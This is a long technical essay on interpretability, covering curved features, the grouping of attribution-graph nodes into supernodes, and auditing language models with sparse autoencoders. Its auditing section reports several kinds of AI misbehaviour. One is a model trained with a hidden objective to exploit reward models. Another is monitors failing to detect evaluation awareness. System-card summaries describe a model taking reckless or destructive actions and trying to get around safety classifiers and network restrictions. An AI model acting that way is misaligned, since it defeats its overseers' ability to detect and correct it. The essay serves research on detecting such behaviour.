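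The descriptions differ greatly in length. If the width also took ten latents, each boundary head would have 100 weights between pairs of latents, and three heads would have 300. Given the two curves, the geometric description needs little more than one offset for each head. A list of 300 weights can be accurate without making it obvious that the model is subtracting. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a complexity tax, which arises when a true description misses simpler structure.

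The researchers still say the latents made the discovery possible. The graph had edges from latents on the previous line break to those that predict a new one. A separate method, QK attribution, showed which pairs of latents most increased a head's attention. The strongest pair combined "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" with "the current count is 35 to 50". Several count latents were often active together at different strengths, which led the researchers to suspect a curve.

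This is good evidence that latents can lead researchers to a geometric account, but it comes from one team's experience with one task. The team's unsuccessful first attempt without a dictionary wasn't a controlled comparison, and another team might have thought to separate count from width without one. The latents weren't sufficient on their own, since the researchers also needed synthetic text to interpret them.

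The geometric account, like a controlled sweep, requires a researcher to know the variable and be able to set it. Gurnee and colleagues described the parts of line breaking that involve meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", only in terms of latents. They present their study as proof that simpler descriptions can exist and call for methods that find them automatically. Until such methods exist, a researcher tracing an unfamiliar behaviour will usually have only the fragmented description, with no way to tell how much simpler it could be.

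### Curvature or frozen attention

Frozen attention causes the graph's biggest omission in line breaking, the comparison of count with width. Other examples from Ameisen and colleagues show this, because graphs fail in the same way where no curved feature seems to be involved. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. When the model picks the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

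| Prompt | Curved variable | Where the deciding step happens | What the graph gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt Sally" | none apparent | attention weights | the source of the word, but not why the model chose it |
| Multiple-choice question | none apparent | attention weights | the letter, but not how the model found the answer |
| 36 + 59 | probably | MLPs | the main steps, in many pieces |
| Line break | yes | attention weights, then later layers | the variables and the final decision, but not the comparison |

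Counting characters depends on attention weights too. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the important heads in the first layer attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then shifts to recent words. One head shifts after about four tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20, and afterwards it favours a count of about 40. The head then adjusts its estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five such heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. An attribution graph can show the adjustment for token length, but it treats the shift in attention as fixed, even though much of the counting depends on that shift.

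Curvature causes a separate problem by splitting a feature across many latents, which also makes the attention problem harder to fix. An attention score depends on a query and a key together, so explaining it means scoring pairs of latents, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically. If each of two variables takes ten latents instead of one, comparing them involves 100 pairs rather than a single pair.

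Attribution graphs also include only active latents by default, a limitation that curved features make more serious. In the aluminum prompt, the latents for a count of 100 are inactive, so the graph doesn't show what the model would do on a longer line. Researchers can combine graphs from many prompts or study the weights between latents directly, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of those weights hard to interpret. Many link latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Addition was an exception, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums and keep only the latents that were active on at least ten of them.

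## Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph into supernodes

Even a pruned attribution graph can contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge nodes that seem to play the same role into a single supernode. They group nodes by what the nodes do on a particular prompt. If a dictionary has split a curve over ten latents, those latents don't always do the same thing, so merging may not put the curve back together.

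### Merging nodes by hand

To build supernodes by hand, a researcher reads the excerpts that most strongly activate each latent, looks at which output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and groups latents that seem to play the same role in the prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating a graph can take one to two hours. In the 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B that it examines, people had sorted an average of 34 latents per graph into about seven supernodes.

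Because edges add, the effect of a group S on a latent t is the sum of A(s → t) over the members of S. This sum is as accurate as the original edges. If the target is also a group, the researcher must combine inputs to several latents, which may have different scales, so the size of the merged edge depends on how the researcher weights the targets. Merging can also hide opposing effects. If one member raises a word's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the merged edge is zero.

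Researchers test a supernode by changing all its members together, usually by multiplying each member's strength by the same number, such as zero to remove the group or two to double it. They then check whether the output changes as they would expect from the supernode's label. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, reversed the latents for a final 6 in 36 + 59.

### Roles and families

Unlike a feature family, which has the same members on every prompt, a supernode contains only latents that are active on the given prompt, grouped by what they do there. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Patel and colleagues suggest that latents for the surrounding Southern states could form one supernode while Texas keeps its own. If the model stores places on a map-like surface, this grouping divides the surface according to what matters for the answer.

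A supernode can also join different concepts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of neurons that lowers the scores of capital cities, state names and state abbreviations. Its neurons all suppress direct answers to geography questions.

The same latent can even change supernodes between prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared graphs for different American states. Latents that appeared in two graphs had the same supernode in 77 percent of cases and a different but appropriate one in 16 percent. For example, 15 latents belonged to "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. The remaining 7 percent of assignments were inconsistent. For questions about books, 40 percent were inconsistent, though they suspect that their method of matching literary names inflated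 this figure.

### Three ways to automate the grouping

Probe prompting, which dates from November 2025, groups latents by how they behave on test prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records where each latent is most active and applies fixed rules in order:

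- A latent that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 percent of the probes, and on no other word, detects that word.
- A latent from layer 7 or later that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" promotes a nearby content word, so it becomes a "Say X" latent.
- A latent with diffuse activity represents a relationship.
- Most of the others represent a broader concept.

The method groups latents with the same role and name into a supernode and leaves out latents whose role or name varies too much between probes.

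ADAG, from April 2026, groups nodes by their causes and effects. For each node, it estimates how much each input token contributed to the node's activity and how much the node contributed to the score of each likely output token. It then compares two nodes by taking the cosine similarity a of their input profiles and the cosine similarity c of their output profiles. It replaces negative values with zero and calculates

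similarity = 2ac/(a + c)

This is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either a or c is zero. Two nodes that push the output in opposite directions therefore have zero similarity, however alike their inputs are. Arora and colleagues chose this measure because steering a group that mixed opposing nodes would have a weaker effect. They average each pair's similarity over all the prompts on which both nodes appear, then use spectral clustering, choosing the number of groups by hand.

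The third method, from August 2026, uses written descriptions of the latents. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five excerpts and the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally renames, merges or drops groups. It is instructed to separate a latent for X from one that promotes X, and both from one that suppresses X. The method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 latents.

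| | Probe prompting | ADAG | Language-model annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 2B |
| Nodes | Transcoder latents | MLP neurons | Transcoder latents |
| Tasks | Capitals, books, products, paintings | Capitals, harmful medical advice, addition | Capitals, 15 annotated graphs, Wikipedia text, addition |

ADAG should also work with latents, but Arora and colleagues tested it only on neurons. Patel and colleagues' method grouped 60 percent of transcoder latents but only 22 percent of neurons.

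### Comparisons with human groupings

The comparisons with human work mostly measure how well people or programs can describe or steer the groups, not how many members the groups share.

Patel and colleagues gave each supernode a description and tested whether a language model could pick out the only one of ten latents that belonged to it. The model succeeded 67 percent of the time for human-made groups and 81 percent for automated groups of similar size. But this test favours the automated method because it used the same kind of machine-written descriptions that the method had sorted. In a second test, where the model had to identify excerpts that activate the group, human-made and automated groups both scored about 82 percent. The automated groups therefore seem about as coherent as the human-made ones, but probably not more so.

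Arora and colleagues started from eight human-made supernodes and compared only human and machine descriptions of them. A language model predicted each supernode's inputs about equally well from the human and machine descriptions (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). It predicted the outputs better from the machine descriptions (0.81 against 0.65), but the machine's score was the best of 20 attempts.

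For the Dallas prompt, probe prompting grouped 458 latents into eight supernodes, while a person had grouped 21 into five. The automated groups carried 53 percent of the influence from input to output, compared with 30 percent for the human groups, which is a modest gain for more than 20 times as many latents.

### Interventions on whole groups

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether their groups could change the model's answer. They suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 73 percent of 2,450 pairs of states. The success rates were 78 percent for books, 42 percent for products and 19 percent for paintings. Using random sets of latents of the same size, drawn from the same layers, worked at most 8 percent of the time.

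These rates depend on choosing the best of seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, and often on searching for a suitable strength. With the same combination for every pair, the best result for the states was 44 percent, and changing the city, state and capital supernodes together gave 31 percent. The groups clearly contain relevant latents, but their labels alone aren't enough to determine which groups to change.

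In a test with Dallas as the target, amplifying the automated groups redirected the model from 40 of the 49 other states, and amplifying the human groups redirected it from 38. The human groups required amplifying only about four latents at a time, compared with 97 for the automated groups. Both conditions used automated groups to suppress the original state, so the test compares the two kinds of group only for amplification.

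Removing ADAG's groups strongly changed the model's answers on some tasks. For the Dallas question, removing a group that promotes capital cities changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". On a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, removing one group of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent, though it also made 21 percent of the answers incoherent. Patel and colleagues found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 capital questions. Removing it lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability.

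The addition results are more relevant to curved features, but they were much weaker. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums and divided the neurons into 256 groups, some with labels such as "sums near 42", "sums near 60" and "sums near 90". The group for 42 was also active for sums near 140, which would make sense if it covered part of a circle on which values repeat every 100. ADAG may therefore have split one curved variable into many supernodes without showing that they belong on one scale. For 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer. Removing a group for even sums did raise the probabilities of 41 and 43 to 2.8 and 1.5 percent, which fits its label.

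Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 resulting supernodes were named for an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named for a digit, a plus sign or some other visible token. The groups still scored 87 percent when a model had to pick out a member from ten latents. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

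### Cutting a curve at the decision boundary

Line breaking would be a harder test because the relevant latents tile a curve and the values they represent aren't written in the text. There are no reported results on it for any of the three methods, but their rules suggest what would happen.

Probe prompting names latents after words. A latent for characters 35 to 55 would peak on whatever word fell there, so its name would change from probe to probe and the method would probably leave it out. The method records where in the probe each latent peaks, but its rules don't use those positions to compare latents. A method based on descriptions would probably merge all the position latents if they shared the label "line-wrapped text". Or it might discard them, because Patel and colleagues tell the model not to make groups for prompt format.

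ADAG would do something more interesting. Take four invented latents that tile the number of characters remaining on a line, with peaks at 18, 12, 6 and 0. As in the aluminum prompt, eight characters remain and the next word needs nine, including its space. Suppose the latents affect the scores of the two possible next tokens as follows:

| Latent's peak (characters remaining) | Effect on line break | Effect on "aluminum" |
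|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 12 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| All four | +0.3 | −0.15 |

If the input profiles of neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the first two latents have an ADAG similarity of 0.95, and so do the last two. The middle two have a similarity of zero because their effects are opposite. ADAG would therefore split the curve between 12 and 6 characters, which are on either side of the nine the word needs.

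The cut helps explain this prompt. A single supernode would have an edge of only +0.3 to the line break, which would hide that it combines effects of +1.7 and −1.4. With two supernodes, a researcher can predict that removing one will make a line break more likely and removing the other will make it less likely. The cut also matches structure in the model, where Gurnee and colleagues found a flat boundary between words that fit and words that don't.

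But the two supernodes could easily mislead a reader, because the model may hold a single value, 8, rather than two competing lines of reasoning about whether there is room. The dictionary has no latent at 8, so it represents that value as a mixture of neighbouring latents on opposite sides of the boundary. A dictionary with a narrow latent at 8 might show almost no conflict.

The boundary between the groups also depends on the next word. A space plus "tin" needs only four characters, so the boundary would fall between 6 and 0, and the latent at 6 would join those that oppose a line break. The grouping therefore correctly describes which latents promote or oppose a line break on one prompt, but it is not a correct list of the model's variables.

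Averaging over prompts could partly fix this. Suppose the boundary falls in each of the three gaps equally often, and latents two steps apart have an input similarity of 0.8. Neighbours then have an average ADAG similarity of 0.63, latents two steps apart have 0.30, and the two at the ends have zero. Similarity now falls with distance along the curve, which is enough to recover the latents' order. But spectral clustering would still return unordered groups.

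ADAG doesn't trace effects through the attention weights either, so it would miss the comparison of character count with line width. The four latents avoid this problem only because they come after the comparison.

### What merging leaves out

Even if a supernode contained every latent on a curve, its total strength wouldn't show the model's position on the curve. If two neighbouring latents have strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, the position is closer to the first. If the strengths are swapped, it is closer to the second, but the total is still 1.2. ADAG loses the same information by averaging the profiles of a group's members.

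The usual test doesn't recover the position either. Doubling every latent on the weekday circle makes Tuesday more intense, and setting them all to zero removes the day, but neither turns Tuesday into Wednesday, which requires lowering some latents and raising others. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for building and testing attribution graphs, allows this because it can set latents to arbitrary values. Birardi and Paulo's swaps also change one value into another, but only between supernodes that already have different names.

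Merging also hides the operation the model performs. If the character count, the line width and the number of characters remaining each had one supernode, a graph could show that the first two affect the third, but not that the model subtracts the count from the width. That information is in the pattern of weights between individual latents, and adding the weights together loses it. The merged graph avoids the complexity tax by leaving out the computation, which a description in terms of a rotation would explain.

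Gurnee and colleagues recovered both the position and the operation for line breaking, but only by hand. None of the three automated methods recovers either. Storing each latent's tuning curve with its supernode would let a researcher estimate the position from the members' relative strengths. Recovering the operation would still require comparing the curves before and after each step.

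## Auditing models with sparse autoencoders

Auditors examine a language model for hidden goals, deception and other problems that ordinary testing might miss. With an SAE, they can search its latents for a concept nobody expected, monitor a latent for a known concept, or change a latent to check whether it causes some behaviour. Curved features could make all three uses fail. SAEs have had disappointing results on safety tasks, but those results have other plausible explanations, and we still know little about the shape of the concepts auditors care about most.

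### Searching for an unexpected concept

An auditor can search for relevant latents by comparing transcripts in which a model misbehaved with ordinary ones, then ranking the latents by how much their average strength differs. Suppose the model represents some property with strength 1 throughout the suspicious transcripts and not at all in the others. If one latent represents the property, its average rises by 1. If five latents tile the property's range and the transcripts are spread evenly over it, each average rises by only 0.2. For the diluted circle with 24 latents, each average rises by about 0.05. An irrelevant latent that responds to a difference in formatting could easily rank above all of these.

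This matters only if the transcripts vary along the curve. If they all have the same value, one tile stands out as clearly as an ordinary latent, though the auditor may notice only that value. Ranking whole families by the length of their combined contribution would avoid the problem, because that length is 1 in all three cases. But the auditor would first need to know which latents belong to each family, and automated labels may not help, since latents on one curve can share a vague label.

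### Monitoring a fifth of the range

Suppose a model represents how sure it is that someone is testing it along a curve from slight suspicion to certainty, and an SAE divides the curve among five latents that don't overlap. An auditor finds the middle latent, labels it "suspects a test", and raises an alarm whenever it is active.

The model suspects it is being tested in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, which are spread evenly over the curve. Each latent also misfires in 0.1 percent of the other 99,000 conversations, and no two misfire in the same conversation.

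| Monitor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle latent | 200 | 99 | 67% | 20% |
| All five latents | 1,000 | 495 | 67% | 100% |

An auditor who checked only the alarms would find the same accuracy in both rows and wouldn't notice the 800 missed cases. Lowering the threshold can't recover them, because the middle latent's strength in those conversations is exactly zero. Raising the threshold misses even more cases. If the latent's strength rises and falls evenly over its range, a threshold at half its peak catches only 100.

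The alarm would also stop if a new version of the model moved from moderate suspicion to near certainty, because the middle latent would no longer fire, and the auditor might mistake this for an improvement. Real tiles overlap, so a single latent would probably detect somewhat more than its share of cases, but the same error could still occur.

The usual checks on a latent don't measure how often the concept appears without activating it. For the latents they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The middle latent could meet both standards. An auditor also needs to collect examples across the concept's whole range, without using the latent to find them, and count how many activate it.

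### Steering with a single latent

The weekday circle shows what can go wrong when an auditor steers with one latent. Monday is at (1, 0), and Thursday's direction is (−0.90, 0.43). Adding the Thursday latent with strength 1 to an activation for Monday gives (0.10, 0.43), which has less than half the normal intensity and points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Strength 2 gives (−0.80, 0.87), which is closer to Thursday but has too high an intensity. Increasing the strength further brings the angle closer to Thursday without ever reaching it, and the vector keeps getting longer. To reach Thursday, the auditor has to remove Monday as well as add Thursday.

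Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle. If they are right, a failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a feature has no effect on the model. Successful experiments also need careful interpretation, because an activation far from the curve may change the output in ways that normal activations don't. Switching off a latent that covers one part of the curve does nothing when the current value lies on another part.

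These problems also affect attempts to remove a known concept. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, points to an experiment on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. The classifier had learned to rely on gender, and researchers could remove the latents related to gender without labelled data that isolated gender. Marks considers this kind of use more important than discovering unexpected problems, although he notes that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. If a concept is tiled, a researcher must remove all its tiles, or the classifier can keep using the rest.

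### A blind auditing game

The best-known success for SAEs in auditing comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data and could use SAEs, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

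The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a realistic audit, but it doesn't isolate their contribution, because the successful teams also had the training data. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability tools is easier than he had realised.

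The game also provides little evidence about curved features. Flaws in reward models are a distinctive topic, so a few latents could probably lead an auditor to the relevant documents even if the dictionary represented everything else badly. In a harder version of the game, the planted objective could depend on a quantity, such as how confident the model is that no one is watching.

### Evidence from system cards

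Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe new models' capabilities and safety tests, show that its researchers use SAEs in real audits, along with several other methods. In the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The clearest case of reliance on single latents is the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then used gradients to estimate how a small change in each latent would affect the output, and so find the latents that mattered. The examples have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Each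 label describes an individual latent, so the concerns about what a label or a single tile leaves out apply here.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that "interpretability analyses" indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The summary doesn't specify whether this evidence comes from single latents, groups of latents or other directions. Anthropic also used automated monitoring of activations to detect when the model was aware of being evaluated but didn't say so, and steered against its awareness of being graded. To assess the model's welfare, Anthropic used emotion probes, which are another kind of direction.

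Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places the analysis of model internals in a section on how far readers can trust the alignment assessment. According to its summary, monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. It found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and no evasion of oversight. The summary doesn't attribute these findings to latents.

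So Anthropic uses single latents to guide some of its investigations, but its audits don't depend on them alone. Evaluation awareness could come in degrees, as in the monitoring example, but none of these summaries mentions a test of whether it does, or of whether one direction covers its whole range.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

The strongest evidence against SAEs as monitors comes from *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to detect prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They had expected a detector built from a few latents to ignore misleading details and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

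The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get past a model's safety training. To make harmless prompts that looked harmful, they placed harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. A second test set of 3,850 examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks not in the training data.

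The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | much worse, and couldn't fit the training data | usually below the linear probe |
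| About 20 latents | nearly perfect | clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | about 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data brought the best single latent close to the linear probe in some cases, but closed only about half the gap overall. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including those from other researchers' attempts to steer models and make them forget information. They still consider SAEs useful for exploration.

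The latents did help to clean the data. One that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe could have learned the same shortcut, so the comparison understates how much the SAE contributed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also expose such shortcuts, and that combining SAEs with standard detectors didn't consistently beat combining standard detectors alone.

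Goodfire, which develops SAE-based tools, argues that such tests may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and data similar to the training data. This concern is reasonable for the wider literature, but it applies less to Smith and colleagues, who tested on unfamiliar data and still found that the linear probe worked better.

### Rival explanations for the failure

Bhalla and colleagues think the geometry of features explains many negative results for SAEs, but it isn't clear that it explains this one. A linear probe, which is a single direction, detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so a detector didn't need to follow a curve. This doesn't prove that harmful intent is one-dimensional, because a linear probe can also succeed on a curved feature, as with weekdays and character counts.

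A probe can also succeed where single latents fail without any curve being involved. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and weapons, with mutually perpendicular directions and one latent each. A probe that adds the five directions separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Each latent alone detects a fifth of the harmful prompts and is zero on everything else, so its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Five latents that tile a curve would give the same score.

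The reconstruction result is more informative because a probe on the reconstruction can use the whole dictionary. If the SAE had tiled harmful intent accurately, this probe should have done about as well as one on the raw activations. It did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so splitting a feature over several latents can't be the whole explanation. The SAE must also have lost or distorted something, which could include part of a curve but could just as well be part of an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

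| Possible cause | How well it fits the results |
|---|---|
| Tiling or dilution | Explains why single latents failed, but not the loss in the reconstruction |
| Absorption | Explains why a general latent would miss some kinds of harmful request, but the test didn't isolate it |
| Missing latents | Explains the failures of both single latents and small groups, and contributes to reconstruction error |
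| Reconstruction error | Directly supported by the probe on the reconstruction, though that probe's loss was much smaller on familiar prompts |
| Latents for misleading cues | Explains why about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts and did worse on new ones |
| Harmful intent isn't a basic concept in the model | Explains why no small group of latents was enough, but makes the probe's success more surprising |

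Smith and colleagues suggest a mixture of causes: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, and their SAEs may represent the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. A good dictionary would also contain latents for misleading cues, so limiting a detector to a few latents wouldn't necessarily make it use the right ones. They don't list curvature as a separate cause, though it could be one reason an SAE represents a concept badly.

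Marks doubts that the experiment tests SAEs at all. Even if an SAE had perfectly divided the activations into understandable concepts, he wouldn't necessarily expect a detector built from a few of them to generalise better than a linear probe. In the same discussion, one of the researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem fair. The result is evidence against using a few latents as a monitor, but weaker evidence about why they fail.

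Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A latent could represent the model's version well and still predict human labels poorly. It might be fairer to test whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request.

Researchers could test directly for tiling by sorting harmful prompts by kind and severity, then checking which prompts activate each latent. Ranges that overlap in a consistent order would suggest that the latents tile a curve, while unrelated clusters would suggest that they represent separate concepts. If the latents from one ordered group together matched the linear probe's performance on unfamiliar prompts, grouping them would have solved the problem.

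### A repair that could encourage tiling

Smith and colleagues also studied latents that fire on more than about 10 percent of tokens and are often hard to interpret. They reduced the number of these latents in JumpReLU SAEs by penalizing the square of each latent's firing frequency. The penalty had a neutral to positive effect on interpretability scores weighted by firing frequency, but made reconstructions slightly worse.

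A reader discussing these results asked whether the latents might be axes of a common multidimensional feature. If so, removing them could replace a compact code with a fragmented one. Suppose five tiles, each active on 4 percent of tokens, could replace one latent active on 20 percent. The original penalty depends only on the total, which is 20 percent either way. The sum of squares falls from 0.04 to 0.008, so the new penalty favours the tiles.

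One of the researchers agreed that something like this was "pretty plausible", and said they had shared the method as an idea for others to explore. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a dictionary could become easier to label yet worse for monitoring with single latents.

### The dimension of safety-relevant concepts

The best-studied curved features are weekdays, months, years and character counts, none of which is a concern in an audit. Of the nine concepts that Bhalla and colleagues examined in Llama, political bias is the most relevant to auditors, and they describe it as one-dimensional. To judge how much curvature matters for audits, we need evidence about concepts such as truthfulness, emotion and persona.

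For truthfulness, some of the evidence does involve two dimensions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a plane. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other tracks it with the opposite sign for negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". In an idealised version, the four cases lie at the corners of a square:

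| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two coordinates. It would then give 2 for true affirmative statements, −2 for false ones, and 0 for every negated statement, whether true or false. The first coordinate alone separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. So a monitor for lies can fail because its training data covered too few kinds of statement, even when a single direction would have been enough.

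This plane probably isn't a multidimensional feature in the strict sense. Affirmative statements vary only along one diagonal of the square and negated statements only along the other, so the distribution is a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition. An auditor could treat it as a few one-dimensional features, but real activations are less tidy than a square, so the auditor would have to run the test on them to be sure.

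Persona research usually starts from single directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) finds a direction for a trait such as sycophancy by subtracting the model's average activation without the trait from its average activation with it, then uses these directions to monitor and steer models. But subtracting two averages always gives one direction, however many dimensions the trait has. The same calculation would give a direction for Tuesday, even though some models represent the days of the week in a circle, so finding a direction for a persona doesn't show that the persona is one-dimensional.

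Emotions may be the most likely of these concepts to have a curved representation. Psychologists often arrange them in a circle according to how pleasant and how intense they are, and a model that learned from human writing might represent them similarly. Separate probes for fear and joy would work on such a circle too, so the success of emotion probes can't show whether the representation is curved either. Researchers have also disagreed about whether refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, is represented by one direction or several.

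Researchers have shown that SAEs spread some ordered quantities, such as weekdays and character counts, over several latents. The claim that they do the same with deception or evaluation awareness is an extrapolation. It seems more plausible for concepts that come in degrees, such as confidence or severity, than for a specific hidden goal.

### When no latent turns up

An auditor who finds no latent for deception can't conclude that the model has no such concept. Templeton and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts seem to need larger dictionaries. A rare hidden goal might not get a latent even if it were one-dimensional. If it were tiled across several latents, they might all have been too weak or too vaguely labelled to attract attention.

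Finding a latent for a behavior doesn't show that the model engages in it. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20 percent suspicion that the model represents a particular hidden goal. If the search finds such goals 90 percent of the time when they exist, a failure lowers the suspicion to 2.4 percent. If it finds them 20 percent of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 17 percent.

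Researchers can estimate that success rate by planting known goals in copies of a model, as in the auditing game, and counting how many the search finds. Some of the planted goals should depend on a quantity, or the estimate will provide little evidence about curved features. An auditor can also train probes for related known concepts on both the raw activations and the SAE's reconstructions. A large gap in performance between the two sets of probes means the dictionary has lost relevant information. A small gap on familiar prompts is only weak evidence that it hasn't, since in DeepMind's test the gap became large only on new prompts.

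Marks thinks many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would require a complete and accurate list of what a model represents. He never expected that much and is content to use SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations. For that purpose, a latent that covers only part of a curve can still give an auditor a useful lead to follow up with other tests. A guarantee of safety would require the whole curve and every other relevant feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate even for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. When a search finds nothing, an auditor should report which dictionary, prompts and groups of latents it covered and how often the method has found planted goals, and should rely on other evidence before calling the model safe.
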